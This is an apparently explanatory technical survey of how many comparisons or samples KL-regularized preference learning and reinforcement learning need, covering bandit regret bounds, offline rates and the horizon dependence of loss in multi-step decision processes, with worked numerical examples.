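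The loss can fall faster when the rewards come from a short list of possible values. If developers know that the gap between two responses is either c or −c for a fixed c, the probability of a wrong guess falls exponentially with the number of votes n, and so does the loss. This doesn't contradict the bound, which lets c shrink with ε. If the gap can be any number, the loss under the KL penalty shrinks like 1/n, even when one response is clearly better.

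Without the penalty, learning is much faster when one response is clearly better. Suppose two responses have a true gap of 1, and people compare them 100 times. The better response loses the majority vote with probability below one in a million, so choosing the majority winner has an expected loss below 0.000001 in plain reward. With the penalty, a uniform reference and η = 1, the expected loss in J is about 0.005, because the penalized policy depends on the size of the gap and not only on its sign. The square therefore saves comparisons when responses are close in reward, but the penalized problem can need more comparisons when they are far apart.

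### Learning by trial and error

The goal in online learning is to keep the regret, the total loss over all T rounds, small. Ji and colleagues studied the K-armed bandit, which corresponds to a single prompt with K unrelated responses and one noisy rating per round. They proved lower bounds that nearly match the upper bounds for KL-UCB described earlier.

After t rounds, each response has about t/K ratings, so the loss in round t is roughly of order ηK/t under the squared law and √(K/t) under a linear one. Over T rounds, these losses add up to order ηK·log T and √(KT), respectively. The loss per round is smaller under the squared law once t exceeds η²K. If η is above √(T/K), that never happens within T rounds, and the penalty saves no comparisons.

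| Penalty | Regret of the KL-UCB method, at most of order | Regret of any method in the worst case, at least of order |
|---|---|---|
| η below √(T/K) | ηK·log²T | ηK·log(T/(η²K)) |
| η above √(T/K) | √(KT·log T) | √(KT)/log K |

With 1,000 responses and a million rounds, √(T/K) is 32. At η = 20, the first 400,000 rounds fall in the slow regime, and the lower bound is about 18,000, compared with 32,000 for √(KT), so the square can save little. At η = 1, the lower bound is 6,900, but the upper bound of ηK·log²T is about 190,000, worse than √(KT). Constants could change these figures, but the extra factor of log T, about 14 here, can keep the upper bound from showing any benefit at realistic horizons. Ji and colleagues suspect that this factor is an artifact of requiring the bound to hold with high probability in all rounds at once.

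In the earlier example, two reward functions differ on a single response. The factor of 1/K in the loss leaves a regret of order η, with no dependence on K, so Ji and colleagues use a harder example to prove their lower bound for heavy penalties. They let half of the responses each have a reward of either 1/2 + δ or 1/2 − δ, so that mistakes on many responses add up.

A second difficulty is that the hardest δ in round t is about √(K/t), which shrinks as learning proceeds, while the true rewards must stay fixed. Ji and colleagues solve this by spreading the possible rewards evenly over an interval. In every round, the interval contains pairs of rewards that are hard to tell apart, which produces the factor of log T.

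They also ran KL-UCB for a million rounds on four responses with rewards δ, 2δ, 0 and 0 and a uniform reference. For each η, they tried many values of δ and kept the largest regret. Without a penalty, the regret grew like √t after the first 100 rounds. With η at 5, 20, 100 or 500, its growth slowed over time, with a stronger slowdown for smaller η. The rough calculation puts the slowdown at η²K rounds, which is 100, 1,600, 40,000 and 1 million, respectively.

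The same change of regime occurs with a fixed dataset of n ratings. In *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization*, Ji, Di and colleagues (2026) studied S prompts with A responses each and data from π_ref. They showed that the best achievable loss is of order √(SAC/n) until n reaches about η²SAC, and of order ηSAC/n after that, where C is the coverage coefficient C^π* defined earlier. The KL-PCB method achieves both rates up to logarithmic factors. With 1,000 prompts, 10 responses per prompt, C = 2 and η = 20, the faster 1/n rate begins at about 8 million ratings, when the loss has already fallen to about 0.05.

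Earlier lower bounds lacked the factor of A in the slow regime because they used examples with a single best response. If that response has a reference probability of 1/A and the penalty is very light, C is about A, so a separate factor of A can't be distinguished from C. The new examples have many equally good responses. Without a penalty, always giving any one of them would be optimal, but with even a very light penalty, π* divides its probability among all of them in proportion to π_ref. If all responses are equally likely under π_ref and a third of them are best, C is only about 3 for any A. But each response receives only n/A ratings, so its reward error is of order √(A/n).

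### The synthetic experiment

Zhao and colleagues tested their 2024 theory on artificial data. Each prompt was a random unit vector in ten dimensions. Each of five responses had a hidden vector of norm 5, and its reward was the inner product of that vector with the prompt. The reference policy chose among the responses uniformly at random. In ten repetitions, collecting half of the comparisons from π_ref and half from an intermediate policy gave a much smaller loss than collecting the same number from π_ref alone. The strength of the KL penalty also markedly affected how many samples were needed.

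The experiment isolates the effect of where the data come from, since the assumptions about the reward hold by design. The candidate rewards include the true one, and the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model. With only five responses, the Gibbs policy is also easy to compute exactly. The experiment gives little evidence about responses that the reference policy almost never produces, because every response has a reference probability of 20% and no policy can make one more than five times as likely.

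The setup also shows how pessimistic exp(B) can be. Rewards can range from −5 to 5, so B is 10 and exp(B) is about 22,000. But two responses to a random prompt typically differ in reward by only about 2.2, and at that gap one comparison provides more than a third of the information it would provide at a gap of zero.

The effect of the penalty strength is weaker evidence for the squared law, because a heavier penalty also reduces the loss of a policy that has learned nothing. In this setup, the untrained reference policy would have a loss of only about 0.1 at η = 0.1. A method with a slow rate would therefore also seem to need fewer samples under a heavier penalty. To separate the two rates, one has to fix η and measure how the loss shrinks as n grows, which is closer to what Ji and colleagues did with their regret curves. Comparisons can determine 40 of the reward's 50 weights in this setup,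 so if they are drawn from π*, the loss should approach a curve proportional to 1/n, equal to 40·η/n or somewhat higher because of the lopsided pairs.

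## Does the square survive over many steps?

So far the policy has made one choice per prompt, but an agent makes many. A coding agent, for example, reads a file, edits it, runs the tests and reacts to the result. Over such a sequence, the loss still scales with the square of the error, but the error is now in the estimated long-run values instead of the reward. It is harder to determine how fast the loss grows with the number of steps, and most proofs have given rates that are too high.

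### Long-run values replace rewards

A Markov decision process is the standard model of sequential choice. At each of H steps, the agent is in a state s, picks an action a and receives a reward r(s, a). The environment then moves to a new state s′, possibly at random. A policy now assigns a probability to each action in each state. The objective J is the average total reward minus 1/η times the KL divergence from the reference policy, summed over the states the agent visits.

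The value of an action depends on what follows it. The soft Q-function adds the best attainable value of the next state to the immediate reward:

Q*(s, a) = r(s, a) + E[V*(s′)], with V*(s) = (1/η)·log Σ π_ref(a|s)·exp(η·Q*(s, a)).

V* is zero after the last step, so Q* and V* can be computed backwards from the end. In each state, π* is the Gibbs policy with Q* as its reward. *Bridging the Gap Between Value and Policy Based Reinforcement Learning* (2017) shows that, with an entropy penalty, any values and probabilities that satisfy these relations for every action must be optimal.

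If the environment is deterministic, we can treat a whole sequence of actions as one response, because the KL divergences at each step add up to the divergence between the distributions over sequences. This applies to a language model that writes an answer token by token. It fails in a random environment, because a Gibbs policy over whole sequences would change the probabilities of the environment's random outcomes as well as those of the actions.

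Liu illustrates this with a gamble. With a small probability q, one action gives a reward of 1 at every later step, and otherwise it gives nothing. The other action gives a reward of 1/4 at every later step. Liu multiplies a reward k steps ahead by γᵏ, so the effective number of steps is H = 1/(1 − γ). Take H = 40, η = 0.5, a uniform reference and q of about 1 in 22,000. Then π* gambles 0.8% of the time, while a policy optimized as if it could also choose the gamble's outcome gambles 99% of the time. Learning that second policy takes a number of samples of order exp(ηH/2), about 22,000 here. In Liu's simulations, 8 samples per action brought the average error in π*'s probability below 0.1.

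### The loss adds up along the agent's own path

The one-step identity, by which the loss is 1/η times a KL divergence, applies in every state with Q* as the reward. For any policy π,

V*(s) = E_π[Q*(s, a)] − (1/η)·KL(π‖π_ref) + (1/η)·KL(π‖π*).

The value of π itself, V^π(s), satisfies the same equation with its own Q-function and without the last term. Subtracting gives

V*(s) − V^π(s) = (1/η)·KL(π‖π*) + E_π[V*(s′) − V^π(s′)].

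The last term is the same gap one step later. Repeating the substitution until the end gives the multi-step identity:

J(π*) − J(π) = (1/η)·E_π[Σ KL(π(·|s_h)‖π*(·|s_h))],

where the sum runs over the steps h. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) contains a proof for discounted rewards and an entropy penalty.

The average is over the paths of π, not π*. If a trained agent enters a state in 10% of its runs, and its policy there has a KL divergence of 0.5 from π*, that state adds 0.05 to the loss at η = 1. A state that the agent never reaches adds nothing, even if π* visits it often. The loss from missing that state is counted at the earlier state where the agent took a different path.

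### Squared errors, counted too often

Suppose training uses an estimate Q̂, so that in each state π̂ is the Gibbs policy for Q̂. The one-step bound then holds in every state, and

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ (η/8)·E_π̂[Σ osc(Q̂ − Q*)²],

where the spread is taken over the actions in each visited state. Tiapkin and colleagues derived a version with the largest absolute error for an entropy penalty, applying the smoothness of the soft value at each step and passing the remaining gap on to the next.

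The error enters this bound squared, but the bound adds up the worst case at every step. Suppose the agent knows how the environment behaves and only the reward is wrong, with the errors at each step lying in an interval of length δ. With j steps left, the error in Q̂ can have a spread of up to jδ. Summing the squares over all H steps gives a bound of roughly ηH³δ²/24.

The loss can grow only like H². To show this, introduce the reward error gradually, as in the one-step case, and let D_t(s, a) be the average total error from action a onward under the intermediate policy π_t. The same derivation gives

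J(π*) − J(π̂) = η·∫₀¹ t·E_{π_t}[Σ Var_{a∼π_t}(D_t(s_h, a))] dt.

The total reward error over a run varies because the agent's actions are random and because the environment is random. These two contributions to the variance add up, and the formula contains only the agent's part. It therefore cannot exceed the variance of the total error, which lies in an interval of length Hδ. The variance is at most H²δ²/4, and so

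J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ (η/8)·H²·δ².

With 20 steps, η = 1 and δ = 0.1, this bound is 0.5, compared with 3.6 from the step-by-step worst cases. The step-by-step bound is looser because it counts the same late errors again at every earlier step.

### Replacing the policy one step at a time

In their 2025 paper on online learning, Zhao and colleagues proved the first regret bound for this problem that grows like log T over T runs. Their proof uses a combined policy that follows the learned policy π̂ for the first h steps and π* afterwards. This policy is π* at h = 0 and π̂ at h = H. Increasing h by one changes the policy at only one step, and π* is followed after that step, so the change in value is a one-step loss with Q* as the true reward.

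The method is optimistic, like KL-UCB, so each one-step loss is at most η times the average squared error of Q̂ under π̂. The error at step h is at most the expected sum of the Bellman errors from h onward, where a Bellman error is the amount by which Q̂ at one step exceeds the reward plus the estimated value of the next state. The older analysis bounded the loss by the sum of the Bellman errors without squaring it, which leads to a regret of order √T.

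Squaring a sum of up to H errors costs a factor of H, and adding the bounds for H steps costs another. The regret is therefore of order

η·H²·d·log(N·T·H),

where d is the eluder dimension summed over the steps and N counts the candidate value functions. The paper leaves the extra dependence on H to future work.

The factor H² also depends on Q* lying between 0 and 1. If each step can give a reward of up to 1, Q* can reach H. Dividing every reward by H brings Q* back into that range but replaces η with ηH, and converting the regret back to the original units multiplies it by another H. At a fixed η the bound is then of order ηH⁴·d, although a footnote in the paper mentions only one additional factor of H.

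### The exact dependence on the horizon

Liu settled the question for a simpler learning setting, in which the rewards are known and a simulator returns a random next state for any of K state–action pairs. The method samples each pair N times, estimates the transition probabilities from the observed frequencies, and computes the best policy for the estimated process.

A wrong transition probability acts like a reward error, because it makes the average value of the next state too high or too low. The resulting error in Q̂ is of order √(H³/N), ignoring logarithms. Squaring this error, multiplying by η and summing over H steps gives a loss of order ηH⁴/N. Liu instead tracks the error along the path of π̂ as a running total whose random changes are uncorrelated, so the variance of the total is the sum of their variances. This reduces the loss to order ηH³/N.

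The total number of samples needed for a loss of ε is then, up to logarithms and a minimum of order KH,

K·H³/(ε·max(ε, 1/η)).

This equals ηKH³/ε when ε is below 1/η and KH³/ε² otherwise. Learning without a penalty also takes order KH³/ε², so the fast rate comes with no extra factor of H.

*Value Mirror Descent for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gave the best earlier guarantee, H³/ε² for general convex penalties and H⁵/ε for strongly convex ones. The table compares the formulas for K = 1,000, H = 20 and η = 1, leaving out constants and logarithms.

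| Guarantee | Order of the number of samples | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow rate | KH³/ε² | 80 billion | 8 trillion |
| *Value Mirror Descent for Reinforcement Learning*, fast rate | ηKH⁵/ε | 320 billion | 3.2 trillion |
| Worst case at every step | ηKH⁴/ε | 16 billion | 160 billion |
| Liu | ηKH³/ε | 800 million | 8 billion |

If the fast rate has a factor of H⁵, it improves on the slow rate only when ε is below 1/(ηH²), which is 0.0025 here. If the factor is H³, ε only needs to be below 1/η.

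Liu also proves that no algorithm can do better by more than constant and logarithmic factors, even one that chooses each sample after seeing the earlier ones. This lower bound holds for ε up to order min(H, ηH²).

Liu does not settle how many samples are needed when the penalty is very heavy and ε is between order ηH² and order ηH³. The variance argument for reward errors closes this gap if, as in the one-step case, we treat the true reward as the error of the untrained reference policy. The total discounted reward lies between 0 and H, and discounting at most doubles the constant in the earlier bound, so the reference policy loses at most ηH²/4. No data is needed when ε is above that level.

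### An example that can be worked by hand

The lower bound uses a small process in which the agent first chooses between two actions. Each action leads to a loop that gives a reward of 1 per step until the process leaves it for good. We can calculate the loss directly when the two loops are equally good. In Liu's example for H = 20, the process stays in a loop with probability 0.9825 at each step, which gives the loop a value of 14.25. This value changes at a rate of about 203 per unit of the staying probability.

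An estimate of the staying probability from N samples has a variance of 0.0172/N, so the estimated gap between the two actions has a variance of about 2 × 203² × 0.0172/N, or 1,421/N. With equally likely actions, the loss is η/8 times the squared error in the gap, so the average loss at η = 1 is 177.7/N. In Liu's simulations with 100,000 samples per pair, the average loss was 177.9/N.

As the horizon H grows, the sensitivity to the staying probability grows like H², so its square grows like H⁴, while the variance of the estimate falls like 1/H. The loss therefore grows like H³. Liu measured an exponent of 3.02 for horizons from 20 to 320, choosing the hardest gap between the loops at each horizon.

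For any fixed process, N times the expected loss approaches

(η/2)·Σ d(s)·E[Var_{a∼π*}(Z(s, a))],

where d(s) is the discounted number of visits that π* makes to state s, and Z is the limit of √N·(Q̂ − Q*). This is the multi-step form of the leading term (η/2)·Var_{π*}(Δ). Among methods that sample every pair equally often, none can have a smaller constant on all processes close to the given one.

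Liu tested this formula on the seven decision problems mentioned earlier, which included versions of the two loops, randomly generated processes, and a ring of 100 states. The largest discrepancy, 2.1%, was smaller than the standard error of that simulation. With 10,000 samples per pair instead of a million, the formula was off by up to 5.6%.

The factor H³ requires repeated visits, because a pair that the agent visits H times contributes the same error each time, and these errors add up instead of partly cancelling. When Liu unrolled each loop into a chain of separate states with the same transition probabilities, the exponent fell from 3.07 to 2.06. An agent whose state includes its whole history never revisits a state, but it has far more states to learn about, so K grows.

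Sampling unevenly also helps. Only the two loops in the example are random, so taking nearly all samples from them reduces the loss by a factor of 2.5 compared with sampling all five pairs equally. In simulation, the factor was 2.57.

These results do not transfer directly to language-model agents, which have too many possible states to list and usually no simulator that can start from any of them. The constants in the upper bound are also very loose. The guarantee applies only when the number of samples per pair exceeds about 12,500·H times a logarithm, and most of Liu's simulations used fewer.

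### Learning from a fixed set of runs

Without a simulator, developers may have only recorded runs. Hao, Jiang and Qiu (2026) study Q-learning in this setting in *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization*. The algorithm goes through the runs one at a time. For each recorded action, it moves the estimate of Q partway toward the reward plus the current soft value of the next state, moving it less on later visits to the same state-action pair.

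The proof tracks the average squared error of Q̂ backwards from the last step. Each step back multiplies the error by at most 1 + 5/H and adds some sampling noise. Over H steps, these factors multiply to at most e⁵, about 148, for any H.

However, the plain algorithm picks up another factor of exp(2ηj) at a step with j steps left, because two Gibbs policies can differ by this ratio when values range up to j, as they could by exp(2η) in the bound for greedy sampling. The product of these factors over all steps is exp(ηH(H + 1)), which is about 20 at H = 5 and η = 0.1 but about 10¹⁸² at H = 20 and η = 1. Choosing η = 1/H² keeps the product near 3, but then optimization can raise J by at most 1/8 above the reference policy, while the total reward can be as high as H.

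Pessimism removes the exponential factor. The second algorithm subtracts a margin from each update and never lets an estimate decrease, so Q̂ stays below Q* while approaching it. The final estimate is then at least as accurate as every earlier one, which saves a further factor of H. To reach a loss of ε, the algorithm needs about

η·H⁷·S·A·C/ε

recorded steps, where S and A are the numbers of states and actions. C is the largest ratio between how often π* and the policy that produced the data reach the same state and action at the same step.

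Hao and colleagues compare this with pessimistic Q-learning for plain reward, which needs order H⁴·S·C/ε². With four actions, H = 20 and η = 1, the fast guarantee is smaller only when ε is below about 0.00003. The comparison is rough because the two methods optimize different objectives, so their best policies and values of C differ.

For a single state, the upper and lower bounds of Ji and colleagues differ only by logarithmic factors. For many steps without a simulator, Liu lists upper bounds with factors of H⁵ for online learning and H⁷ for fixed data, but no lower bound that depends on η for either. The H⁷ may well be an artifact of the proof, as the H⁴ and H⁵ factors for learning with a simulator were.
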